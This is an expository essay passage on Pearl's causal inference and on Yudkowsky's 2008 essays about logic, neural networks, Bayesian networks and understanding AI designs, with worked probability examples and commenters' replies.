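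These results concern the worst case, and many useful networks are much easier. Tables with many zeros and ones let a program skip impossible cases, and by 2010 this had made some networks with large treewidth manageable. In an exercise in his 1988 book, Pearl had also suggested passing messages around the loops until they stop changing. They may never stop changing, and the result may be wrong. In the mid-1990s, however, researchers realised that one of the best methods for decoding noisy transmissions was the same algorithm. According to Darwiche, this algorithm then dominated work on approximate inference for more than a decade.

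The rationalists knew about the limits of Pearl's algorithm. Robin Hanson commented on one of Yudkowsky's posts that it worked only for a tree of causes and effects, that other networks were provably hard, and that the best way to update them was still an open question. He wanted a better method for prediction markets on combinations of events. Another commenter replied that the algorithm also covers polytrees and that junction trees were the state of the art for exact inference. When Yudkowsky recommended Pearl's 1988 book in 2012, he wrote more cautiously that local message passing gives the correct result "in many cases".

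These limits weaken the hope that Jaynes's standard would show people how to build AI. Any large system has to approximate, and probability theory alone does not determine which approximation will be good enough.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same illness, and half of them choose to take a drug.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
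| Men | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Women | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who did not, 60% against 40%, but the drug made recovery less likely among men and among women. The overall figures are misleading because men were more likely both to take the drug and to recover regardless of it. Sex is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

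Write X for taking the drug, Y for recovery and Z for sex. P(Y | X) is the probability of recovery among people seen to take the drug. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it to everyone needs a different quantity, which Pearl writes P(Y | do(X)): the probability of recovery if someone makes the patients take it. The network's joint distribution is

P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes how men and women choose for themselves whether to take the drug. When the doctor decides, this no longer applies. Pearl's rule is to delete the factor and leave the others alone:

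P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z), summed over z

Half of the patients are men, so the drug gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. Withholding it gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. The doctor should withhold it, although the patients who took it did better.

The same numbers could describe a different case, in which the first row is patients whose blood pressure was low after the treatment period and the second is patients whose blood pressure was high. The drug lowers blood pressure, which helps people recover. Z is now an effect of the drug, so the network has no factor for Z's influence on X that needs deleting, and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). The drug raises recovery from 40% to 60%, and the doctor should prescribe it. The same 1,000 records lead to opposite decisions, depending on the direction of the arrow between X and Z.

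*Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (Pearl, 2001) discusses this pair of cases, using a 1981 paper by the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick. Lindley and Novick had seen that the right analysis depends on the story behind the table, but they chose not to discuss causation because they thought the concept was not well defined. Pearl answers that a graph and a probability distribution together define it precisely. The geneticist Sewall Wright had already combined causal diagrams with linear equations in the 1920s, but the do-operator works without assuming that the relationships are linear.

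If nobody had recorded the patients' sex, the formula above could not be used. Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, is a set of rules for converting expressions containing "do" into ordinary probabilities. A researcher can use it to tell from the graph whether the available data are enough for this conversion and, if not, which further observations or experiments would be.

### Why Pearl was only half a Bayesian

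Pearl wrote that he became a Bayesian in 1971 for three reasons: it is silly to ignore what we know, it is natural to express that knowledge as probabilities, and mistakes in the starting probabilities lose their influence as data accumulate. Thirty years later, he fully accepted only the first.

Pearl had come to doubt the second because most human knowledge is about causes. Probability theory can express that mud and rain occur together, but not the statement "mud does not cause rain". He gives the example of a switch that turns on two lights, one a split second before the other. In one version, the switch is wired to both lights. In the other, it turns on the first light, which triggers the second. The probabilities and the timing are identical in both versions, but interfering with the first light affects the second only when the first triggers it.

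The third reason fails for causal beliefs. Suppose an analyst has the drug records without labels for the rows, and gives equal odds to Z being a cause or an effect of taking the drug. Either arrangement can produce any table of records, so the analyst needs an experiment or outside knowledge to settle the question, and more records will not help. Pearl makes the same point about smoking and lung cancer, where assumptions about the causal effect still matter however large the non-experimental sample.

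Pearl breaks with Bayesianism less than his title suggests. A reasoner can assign probabilities to causal graphs, as to any other hypotheses, and update them using experimental results. Pearl argued that a Bayesian should find a causal graph at least as legitimate as a subjective prior, and he wanted to add causal vocabulary to Bayesian methods. Like Chapman in his argument about predicate calculus, he objects to treating probability theory as a complete language for knowledge. Still, this limitation is serious for anyone building a robot, because a robot given only the joint distribution of the drug records could predict who would recover but could not determine whether to hand out the drug.

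Pearl's account of causes also raised a puzzle for the rationalists, who held that probabilities are in the mind. A LessWrong discussion, *Causation, Probability and Objectivity*, considers the worry that if causes are defined by probabilities, they must be in the mind too, and an ideal reasoner could never be wrong about them. One reply in the discussion is that Pearl treats causality as primitive and does not define it in terms of probability.

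### What the rationalists took from Pearl

Yudkowsky had cited Pearl's half-Bayesian essay in *Timeless Causality* (2008), a post in his series on quantum physics. The physicist Julian Barbour had proposed that time does not exist and that the universe consists of separate configurations, each a complete "now". Yudkowsky wanted to keep cause and effect even without time, so he needed a way to tell causes from effects without knowing which came first.

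In his example, two siblings, Alpha and Betty, may each decide independently to throw a rock through a window when their parents are away. Someone who knows the parents are away learns nothing about Betty from what Alpha did, because two effects of the same known causes are independent. Someone who knows only that the window is broken will suspect Betty on learning that Alpha is innocent, because two causes of a known effect are usually dependent.

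In the general case, a long record of two variables can show which way causality runs, even if we don't know which end of the record is the beginning. If L, M and R are three neighbouring moments in the record, in that order, causality runs from L to R when the two variables' values at M are conditionally independent given both values at L, but not given both values at R.

The test works, but it makes the causal assumption that each variable's next value arises separately from the previous pair. On the need for such assumptions, Pearl quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's principle, "no causes in, no causes out". Yudkowsky also admitted that the test does not directly apply to Barbour's universe, whose laws are deterministic and work equally well in both directions in time. He tentatively suggested extending the test to physics, and the idea appealed to later researchers in his circle.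 *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* quotes Scott Garrabrant, who developed a related theory, calling the Pearlian view "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein".

*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, from October 2012, was meant as a standard introduction. Its main example is an invented survey of about 420,000 people, recording whether they are overweight, whether they exercise and whether they have recently used Reddit. About 14% of people use Reddit, whether or not they are overweight. But people who exercise are less likely to be overweight and less likely to use Reddit. If exercise reduced both, overweight people would be more likely than others to use Reddit, but the survey shows no such link. Yudkowsky concludes that, in this population, being overweight and using Reddit both reduce exercise, and exercise affects neither.

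The data support only part of this conclusion. Unless opposing effects cancel exactly, they count against exercise causing weight loss. They don't establish that being overweight reduces exercise, because a gene that caused both weight gain and inactivity would produce the same figures. Yudkowsky conceded this in a footnote and argued that the extra cause made the gene explanation less probable. Commenters pointed out that the conclusion also assumes causes never run in a circle. Weight and exercise may well affect each other from month to month, but a single survey treats each as a one-time event.

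*A Bayesian Explanation of Causal Models*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, criticises the essay for spending most of its length on extracting causal models from statistics. The essay describes randomised experiments but never introduces the do-operator. It also treats "Bayesian network" as another name for a causal model, which one commenter objected to in 2012. A Bayesian network only has to factorise a probability distribution correctly, and a network with an arrow from Z to X does that for the drug records as well as one with an arrow from X to Z. The arrows become causal only when someone also claims that they predict the effects of an intervention.

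## The 2008 essays against choosing between logic and neural networks

Four years before his introduction to causal diagrams, Yudkowsky used Bayesian networks as a counterexample to the idea that AI must be based on either logic or neural networks. People who heard that he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, the rule-based programs of logical AI. He thought this was a bad question and explained why in three posts on Overcoming Bias in November 2008: "Selling Nonapples" on the 13th, "The Nature of Logic" on the 15th and "Logical or Connectionist AI?" on the 17th. The LessWrong wiki groups them as one sequence. The first is about a dispute in robotics, the second is about logic, and only the third discusses neural networks.

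### Wagons made of nonwood

*Selling Nonapples* begins with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who proposed the "subsumption architecture" in the 1980s. A robot built this way has no central planner or model of the world. It consists of many small modules that react to events and send each other signals at any time. In the standard example, when an insect-like robot's leg hits an obstacle, the robot lifts the leg higher without representing the obstacle internally. Brooks expected intelligence to emerge from the interaction between such reflexes and the environment.

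Yudkowsky understood that few commercial systems used the architecture because it was nearly impossible to program. A single reflex is easy to write, but when many reflexes exchange signals at unpredictable moments, the programmer has to work out whether they will behave sensibly together, and the architecture doesn't help with that.

Yudkowsky compared the idea to a wagon that keeps catching fire. One of the builders proposes making it from nonwood and using it to take nonapples to market, since people buy far more nonapples than apples. The other builders would know roughly what to fetch if asked for wood, but "nonwood" could mean iron, paper or butter. In the same way, "asynchronous" just means "not synchronous". Synchrony is one way to stop two processes from interfering with each other, and a programmer who gives it up has to find another. Yudkowsky concluded that many AI architectures,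 and many policies in general, are "just protests" rather than choices. Robin Hanson added that economists constantly meet people who want to replace equilibrium with non-equilibrium, or selfish agents with non-selfish ones, and that such proposals don't specify very much.

Yudkowsky connected this to the general fact that strong assumptions make learning faster when they are true, and that giving one up without a replacement makes it slower. Suppose three switches control a lamp by an unknown rule. The switches have eight settings, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for when the lamp is on. After someone has tried four settings, 16 rules remain. For any untried setting, eight of these predict that the lamp will be on and eight that it will be off, so someone who assumes nothing has learned nothing about the untried settings. Someone who assumes that the lamp follows a single switch needs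 at most two trials to find it, but will get the wrong answer if the lamp needs two switches at once.

### Stanley and CES

Yudkowsky contrasted Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, who criticised the subsumption architecture and led the team behind Stanley, Stanford's robot car. In 2005 Stanley won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a 212 km desert race for driverless vehicles held by the American military's research agency. The teams received the exact course two hours before the start. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that 23 teams raced, five finished, and Stanford's car was the fastest at just under seven hours.

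Yudkowsky recalled Thrun saying that the key was to combine information from many sensors in a common representation of uncertainty. Suppose a laser puts an obstacle at 10 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and a radar puts it at 13 metres with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and nothing else is known about the distance, Bayes' theorem weights each reading by one over its squared error:

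(10 × 1 + 13 × 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 10.6 metres

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either sensor. The same rule would work with a third sensor. Thrun (2000) had conjectured in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* that robots that track their own uncertainty and act on it outperform robots that don't.

Thrun had also written a programming language, CES, short for "C++ for Embedded Systems". Thrun (1998) explained in *A Framework for Programming Embedded Systems* that CES had two features other languages lacked. It could compute with uncertain information, because a variable could hold a whole probability distribution. A programmer could also teach it part of a program instead of writing that part. The programmer left gaps in the code, and CES filled them from training examples by gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small adjustment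 that trains a neural network.

Thrun used CES to program a robot that delivered mail along corridors, with 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training. He estimated that comparable systems usually take at least a hundred times as much code. A localisation program, which works out where a robot is, shrank from 5,000 lines to 52. Yudkowsky explained that CES makes decisions the programmer would otherwise have to make, whereas the subsumption architecture leaves them to the programmer. The line counts exclude the code of CES itself, and Yudkowsky conceded that Thrun's own skill may have contributed to the results. One commenter looked for CES in the paper on Stanley and found no mention of it.

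Stanley's software also fits the contrast with Brooks less neatly than the post suggests. About 30 modules ran in parallel, with no master process and no synchronisation between them, which made the software a nonwood wagon by Yudkowsky's definitions. But the team replaced what they gave up with specific mechanisms. Every piece of data carried a time stamp from a shared clock, which the modules used to combine data from several sources. Dedicated modules kept the maps, so that all the others worked from consistent information. Stanley is therefore good evidence that builders must replace the order they throw away, but not that decentralised programs are a mistake.

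The evidence for probability is stronger. Stanley's lasers scanned the ground ahead, and the simplest version of its software treated two nearby points as an obstacle if their heights differed by more than 15 cm. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make a flat road look like an obstacle. This rule marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

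The team noticed that the errors grew with the time between the two scans. They modelled the variance of the height difference as proportional to that time, so errors are typically twice as large when the time between scans is four times as long. They then replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic test. A person drove over clear ground, and a program tuned the test's parameters until its map agreed with where the person had driven. False obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of off-road ground marked as obstacles hardly changed.

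This improvement came from probability and learning from examples together, and Thrun and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two. A commenter called Venu similarly said that the team had relied heavily on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers.

### Was subsumption a protest?

Venu also thought the post was unfair to Brooks. Venu argued that asynchronous communication is a definite method, in which a process checks for messages on its own schedule, much as people check their mailboxes. Venu added that if people had built working robots with the architecture, it had to be a real one. One reply was that almost any idea in AI can be made to work on a few examples, and that the deadly words are "now we just have to scale it up".

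Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contradicted Yudkowsky's information. He had asked a roboticist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, about subsumption. The roboticist, who ran a German team that had won the robot soccer world cup, said people liked the approach because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things. As far as he knew, all the top teams used it. Yudkowsky replied that he would treat his own data as unstable until he had more evidence, and suggested that the method might work for a Roomba but not for automated vehicles.

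The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was already hard to reconcile with the post. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that it had no doubt earned more than the Grand Challenge prize. Brooks writes on his website that the subsumption architecture led directly to the Roomba, and that with over 30 million sold it is the most produced robot ever. The Roomba and the soccer robots make it hard to call subsumption a mere protest. The argument about nonapples works against someone whose whole plan is "decentralised" or "emergent", but Brooks had offered more than that.

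### What logic is good for

In the second post, "The Nature of Logic", Yudkowsky used the example of a logical database that deduces that Socrates is mortal. Decades of work on such systems had not produced general intelligence. Yudkowsky had met people who concluded from this that reason itself was at fault and that AI needed emotions. He replied that the program had done little of the reasoning.

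Suppose Socrates is about to drink hemlock. The program performs only one small step in saving him. Somebody must already have noticed that certain objects resemble each other and deserve the common name "human". A person then sees a shape in clothes, picks it out as a single lasting object, recognises it as a human and types that into the database. The program outputs "mortal". The person takes this to mean that the drink could kill Socrates, decides to prevent it, forms a plan and knocks the cup out of his hand.

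Logic contributes even less than that, because it can show that a step is valid but not which of the countless valid steps to take next. When Socrates lifts the cup of hemlock, for example, logic doesn't indicate that this is a good time to ask whether he is mortal. In Yudkowsky's view, logical AI therefore failed because researchers had used the wrong mathematics and applied it to the least interesting part of the problem, not because mathematical thinking itself had failed.

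He did think logic was the right tool for some jobs, such as checking that a computer chip multiplies correctly. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, about 340 trillion trillion trillion, so nobody can test them all. An engineer can instead describe the transistors in logical statements and derive the rules of multiplication from those statements. Each step preserves truth, so the conclusion is true even after a million steps, provided that the statements about the transistors are true.

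With premises that are merely reliable, long chains fail. If each step depends on a new premise that is true 999 times in 1,000, and the premises fail independently, all of them hold with probability

- 0.999^10 = 99% after ten steps,
- 0.999^1,000 = 37% after a thousand,
- 0.999^1,000,000, or less than one in 10^434, after a million.

Statements about transistors, unlike statements about people, are reliable enough for a long chain of logical inference. When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, a commenter objected to the example because transistors obey logic only when engineers make sure they do. In one common type of circuit, a chip must send a 0 as less than 0.4 volts, but the receiving chip accepts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0, so a small disturbance on the wire doesn't cause an error. The commenter's point suggests that logical AI suits an even narrower range of subjects than Yudkowsky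 had described, namely mathematics and machines that people have designed to behave like mathematics.

Logic also has a property called detachment, which means that once someone has proved a statement, they can use it without remembering the proof. Uncertain beliefs lack this property. If someone believes there is a burglar because an alarm went off, news of an earthquake should weaken that belief, since the earthquake could have set off the alarm. The same news should not weaken the belief if it rests on a police report. A database that stores only "there is a burglar" cannot distinguish the two cases.

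Yudkowsky thought non-monotonic logics had caused trouble for years because retracting a conclusion goes against the nature of logic. In a Bayesian network, the police report is just more evidence. In the recession network above, the chance of a burglary given both the alarm and the earthquake is 2.4%. If a police report is 1,000 times more likely with a burglary than without one, it raises that chance to 96%.

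### Calculus sold as a revolt

"Logical or Connectionist AI?" treats neural networks the same way. Yudkowsky had some respect for their mathematics, which he said was to the logic of the Socrates program what Newton was to Aristotle. He dated the perceptron to 1957 and backpropagation to 1974, seventeen years later. Backpropagation seemed so obvious to him in retrospect that, if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed that researchers took a few hours to get there from the perceptron, or three days at most.

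He used this delay to argue against putting off "Friendliness theory", his name for the theory of how to give an AI good goals. He thought that people who put it off because AI was 30 years away misunderstood how slowly mathematics can progress. One commenter used the same example to argue that if such a small step took seventeen years, superintelligent AI was unlikely within 30. The two conclusions are compatible, since slow progress in both fields is still a reason to start early on safety.

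What Yudkowsky objected to was the publicity. "They left out the math", he wrote of the people who promoted neural networks. They had presented the method as a rebellion of flexibility, freedom and decentralisation against rigid logic, when it was only a system with adjustable numbers moving along a gradient. He even called a neural network easier to analyse than a logical database, because more of the work happens inside the computer, where someone can look at it, and less in the head of the person typing. (Elsewhere he treated the opacity of trained networks as a danger.)

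### The lemon glazing fallacy

The rebellion story lends itself to an argument that Yudkowsky called the Lemon Glazing Fallacy: all earlier attempts at AI failed, none of them had lemon glazing, and therefore an AI with lemon glazing will work. People accepted the same reasoning about neural networks because they thought that logic was the only alternative. But the failure of one technique is not in itself a reason to adopt a particular other one, because there are many more to choose from.

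Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. If exactly one of ten equally likely methods leads to AI, ruling one out raises the probability of each of the others from 10% to about 11%. If there were only two methods, ruling one out would raise the probability of the other from 50% to 100%. The failure of logic is therefore strong evidence for neural networks only if one assumes that no other method could work.

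Yudkowsky went further than this. He expected logical AI to fall short of general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, but he based that on his own view of intelligence. The failure of a thousand systems written in Prolog, a logic programming language, was in his opinion not even suggestive evidence. By the Bayesian standard, this is too strong. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being workable, and a 20% chance of having succeeded by now if it is. Its failure so far lowers the chance that it is workable to

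0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

That is evidence, though weak, and how weak depends on the 20%. If a method could only succeed on computers much faster than those available, it had almost no chance of succeeding earlier, so decades of failure should hardly change anyone's mind about it. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had also been failing for 30 years, and he drew no conclusion from that either. The calculation supports him better for neural networks than for Prolog, if neural networks did in fact need faster computers.

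### Systems that fit on neither side

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the division between logic and neural networks was the Bayesian network. It is parallel, decentralised and tolerant of incomplete evidence, all qualities that promoters of neural networks claimed for their own approach. Yet its calculations follow provably from the axioms of probability, which sounds more like logical AI. A programmer can write its probability tables by hand or have the network learn them from data. Yudkowsky regarded the Bayesian network as just another algorithm with its own properties, not as a combination of the two approaches' advantages. He pitied people who tried to escape the dichotomy by proposing a hybrid of logic and neural networks, because they were still choosing from the same two approaches.

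His second example was a robot he had seen in a presentation at the opening seminar of Redwood Neuroscience, a brain research institute. The robot started out walking and learned to run in about a minute, although something stabilised it along one axis. When its builders first showed the video, someone reportedly accused them of speeding it up. A neural network of about twenty neurons, which the builders had worked out from a detailed study of biology, controlled the robot. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole network functioned. It had little in common with networks trained by backpropagation, although the phrase "inspired by the brain" covered both.

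The third was Google's translation program. At a conference the day before he wrote the post, Yudkowsky had met someone who considered it a triumph for the side of chaos, because the team had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of text though none of them spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were not great chess players either, and that as far as he knew Google used well-understood Bayesian algorithms. A Bayesian translator multiplies the probability of an English sentence by the probability of the Arabic text given that sentence, and looks for the English sentence with the highest product.

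Peter Norvig, the textbook author, worked at Google and was at the same conference, so Yudkowsky asked him. Norvig said the team had started with an actual Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky suggested that even the starting calculation had probably not been the real Bayesian one, since it would have assumed conditional independence where there was none. Norvig agreed and joked that they had established what kind of algorithm it was and were "just haggling over the price".

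The exchange shows that people who favor learning from data need not oppose mathematics. It gives weaker support to probability theory. Norvig's team had moved away from the exact calculation, presumably because doing so improved the translations, and had not derived these changes from the theory. Neural networks later replaced such systems in translation, and learned methods also spread through robotics.

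### Replies from the other camps

A user named Marvin Minsky complained that Yudkowsky was repeating misinformation about *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, from people who had not read it. Most of the book is about whether any weights would let a certain kind of network recognise a certain kind of pattern. Backpropagation is a way of searching for weights, so it cannot refute a proof that no such weights exist. The search can also get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution lies further away.

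The commenter added that the book had proved much more than the limit on "exclusive or". Exclusive or is the smallest case of parity, which is whether the number of black points in an image is odd. The book's perceptrons have a layer of detectors that each examine some of the points, and an output unit that adds up the detectors' weighted outputs. The course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* states the theorem that at least one detector must examine all n points to compute their parity.

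The proof uses symmetry. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the votes over every rearrangement of the points still gives the right answer. If no detector depends on more than k points, the averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. The right answer changes each time that number increases by one, so the total must cross the threshold n times as the number goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

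The commenter also claimed that a network without loops needs about as many layers as an image has points to tell whether the image contains one object or several. He admitted that he had no decent proof, and the claim is false for networks that can be very wide. The first stage of such a network can find all pairs of black points joined by a path of at most two steps, the second can find all pairs joined by at most four, and so on. Ten stages of two layers each are enough for 1,000 points, but each stage needs about a billion units. Suitable weights therefore exist, though training might never find them.

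Yudkowsky replied that he had never said the book was invalidated, and that he was "no fan of neurons". The commenter also had little faith in the neural networks of the time, and accused connectionists of keeping quiet whenever a network failed to learn something, perhaps for fear of losing their investors.

Another commenter wondered whether Bayesian networks were the new lemon glazing, though they had been around for 23 years. The warning was fair, because "Logic failed and neural networks failed, so intelligence must be Bayesian" has exactly the form that Yudkowsky had ridiculed. He did have better arguments, namely the proofs from the axioms and the systems that worked. But someone else pointed out that supporters of neural networks also had a positive argument, since their models at least approached the human brain, which does produce intelligence. There is no such argument for lemon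 glazing. The same person conceded that backpropagation is far simpler than what goes on in a single neuron of a rat.

The best objection came from a reader who remembered the 1980s. He wrote that for many people, "neural networks" had stood for continuous computation in general, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. Logical AI was also broad, since its researchers had explored many kinds of logic, but all of these differed from the continuous methods, and the two research cultures differed even more. AI researchers at the time did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers, which he thought might explain part of the seventeen years.

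On this account there really were two camps, and Bayesian networks, with their continuous probabilities, are closer to neural networks than to logic. CES is also on the continuous side because it trains parts of a program by gradient descent. Yudkowsky was right that no law of nature limits AI to two methods, but the division he attacked was a real one in the field, and the most successful methods later came from the continuous side.

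### What the essays predicted

In the three posts, Yudkowsky made one clear forecast, that old-style logical AI would not produce general intelligence, and nothing since has contradicted it. He did not predict that Bayesian networks would win or that neural networks would lose, and he wrote that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real problems.

Still, the essays probably left few readers expecting much from neural networks. Yudkowsky described them as an old idea with good publicity, and most of the systems he admired were probabilistic. Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, quoted Yudkowsky's remark about 30 years of failure to show how critical he had been, and people have since disagreed about how to interpret it.

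The success of deep learning does not make the argument attacked in the essays sound. Someone who bets on red because black has just lost is reasoning badly, even if red comes up. But the success does expose a gap in the essays. By the test of "Selling Nonapples", a neural network trained by backpropagation counts as an apple, because it is a specific design and spares the programmer a great deal of work. The essays offer no way to judge which of many specific designs will improve most as data and computing power grow.

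A few commenters came close to that question while arguing about file sharing. One argued that a single programmer with the right algorithm had made it possible to send films to people's homes, and that AI might arrive just as suddenly. Another replied that similar systems had existed in the 1970s and 1980s, and that Napster and BitTorrent succeeded because connections had become fast enough. They were discussing general AI, and neither applied the point to backpropagation, which was then 34 years old by Yudkowsky's dating.

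## The demand that builders of AI understand what they build

When Yudkowsky compared designs for AI, he asked whether the builder could explain in advance why a design would work. Someone who uses a Bayesian network can derive its answers from the rules of probability, but people who train neural networks usually can't explain what the weights do, even though they know how training sets them.

He cared about this for reasons of both capability and safety. He thought people who did not understand intelligence would fail to build it, and that if they succeeded anyway, they would not know what their AI was going to do.

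Both reasons appear in a conversation that Yudkowsky recounted in a December 2008 post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A man without technical training praised neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes a network work. The man then suggested that intelligence was too hard to understand and that people should build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answered that even if they could, they would have no way to predict a good outcome.

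That "even if" separates the two claims. A powerful AI that nobody understands would refute the claim about capability, but it would be the danger described in the claim about safety.

### Calculators in a world without arithmetic

Yudkowsky had argued for the capability claim a year earlier in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines people who evolved the ability to count and add sheep but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to one hundred, and return an error message for "two hundred plus two hundred". Philosophers argue that the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts expect a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old to take at least a century.

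Everyone has a proposal for making a machine add, but nobody tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store more sums. Others want a machine that learns by observing sets of apples, or one that understands natural language and can collect sums from the Web. One person wants to copy evolution, and another is waiting for computers as powerful as the brain. A third expects to train neural networks that will add without their creators ever understanding how.

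The missing insight is that numbers have internal structure. A table of every sum of two 32-bit numbers needs 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion. A computer chip treats each number as a row of bits and works from right to left. At each position it adds two bits and a carry, so there are only eight cases. To add 21 and 16, it starts with their binary forms, 010101 and 010000. The four positions on the right give 0101. In the fifth, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1, and in the sixth, 0 + 0 plus the carry gives 1. The result is 100101, or 37. The same eight cases cover two hundred plus two hundred, without anyone having entered that sum.

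Yudkowsky's two morals were that the calculators could only play back knowledge that came from outside, and that the researchers did almost anything to avoid filling the gap in their own knowledge. His real-world example was Pearl's work on graphical models, which replaced years of patches to non-monotonic logic with one mathematical explanation. He concluded that "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

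Pearl's success shows that an insight can do better than patches, but not that only an insight can. Yudkowsky had been more careful in an earlier version of the parable, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), where he called the analogy partly unfair because it did not prove that AI's real troubles had the same cause. He also noted that the regularities in a list of sums are real and easy to find, so even a Martian reading the program could work out that it was about arithmetic.

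If a Martian can find the regularities, a learning program may find them too. If the program assumes that the same rule applies at every position, a few sums that include all eight cases can be enough to determine the rule for numbers of any length. The programmer still has to supply a good assumption, but that takes much less knowledge than writing out the rule.

### Flapping wings

People who promoted neural networks often pointed out that the brain is a network too. Yudkowsky attacked this argument in *Failure by Analogy* (November 2008), comparing it to the reasoning of early inventors who built machines that flapped their wings like birds but did not fly. He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that it could just as well be compared to an earthworm's brain. He suggested that brains may work well because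 natural selection improved their design over such a long time, and that neurons were just the only material available.

He suggested asking how shocked one could justifiably be if a prediction failed. If Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, astronomers could justifiably be shocked, because they have tested the theory behind their prediction to many decimal places. Someone who expects house prices to rise because they have not fallen for twenty years has no such justification, and neither does someone who expects a machine to think because it resembles something that does. The Wright brothers, by contrast, could explain without mentioning birds that their aeroplane stayed up because its wings pushed air downwards.

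The Wrights are a less tidy example than Yudkowsky made them. Engineers of the time estimated lift with the formula

lift = k × V² × S × C

where k is a constant for air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights had no theory that gave them C, so they measured it on small model wings in a wind tunnel. They also got the idea of steering by twisting the wings partly from watching birds. They understood a good deal about flight, but some of what they needed came from experiment and some from analogy.

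A commenter called analogies great guess generators, whose guesses still need checking by other means. Yudkowsky made a similar point about mathematics, where analogy works well because people can then prove what it suggested. Engineers can also check a neural network, though less conclusively than by proof, by testing it on examples it did not see in training. Once it passes, it no longer matters much that a poor comparison with the brain inspired it.

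### How strong the capability claim was

Yudkowsky accepted that people could build AI without understanding it. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he listed five popular proposals for doing so and conceded that two would eventually work. One was to copy a human brain part by part. The other was to evolve an AI, though this might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. He made no such concession for running the most advanced neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain.

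Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone hoping for powerful insights should ask how many are needed and how often they occur. He did not find the record of such insights encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people will find them in reasonable time are separate questions. When LessWrong reran the post, a reader objected in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand but that outperform other methods.

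The reader's objection has held up. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the Web, and can translate, write programs and answer questions, though their builders did not first work out how people do these things. Several of the parable's foolish bystanders had proposed something similar. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 post by an admirer of the parable, quotes some of their proposals and concedes that the essay "aged not so well".

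The builders of language models understood a great deal, including the training algorithm and the computers it ran on. They were doing more than hoping that intelligence would emerge from the internet. But they succeeded without the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky had considered necessary in practice.

Theory could even mislead builders. In a comment on *Artificial Addition*, one reader took a result from learning theory, known as VC theory, to mean that a learning machine must limit its complexity to generalise. A model with too many adjustable numbers can fit its examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. He wondered how the brain, with something like 10^12 connections, could learn anything general. Engineers later trained networks with more weights than examples, and many of these generalised well. A builder who had waited for a theory to explain this first would not have tried.

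A weaker version of the capability claim still holds. In 2008, a network's resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to be confident that it would become intelligent.

### What there was to understand

Yudkowsky's idea of what builders needed to understand had changed by then. In *Levels of Organization*, he blamed the failures of AI on the search for a single essence of intelligence. He called this "physics envy" and wrote that "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI." He thought intelligence consisted of many specialised parts that depend on each other.

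He organised his design into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To show how the levels interact, he asked readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with rounded edges. Because a bulb is not flat, something in his mind had replaced the triangle with a pyramid. A glass pyramid would have sharp edges, so something had also smoothed them, all in less than a second. He concluded that a concept such as "light bulb" must have a structure that interacts with vision, and that a bare word in a database could not replace it.

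This design owed more to evolutionary psychology than to probability theory, and it was closer to Minsky's view of the brain than to Jaynes's robot. By December 2008, Yudkowsky was arguing with Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, that the first version of an AI could not leave out Bayes' rule, causal graphs or basic logic. Hanson pointed out that human babies lack Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the system must change its beliefs when evidence is more likely in one case than another, not that it needed a written formula. In a public debate in 2011, he described learning, or Bayesian updating, as a core trick behind intelligence, though he admitted that exact updating takes too much computation.

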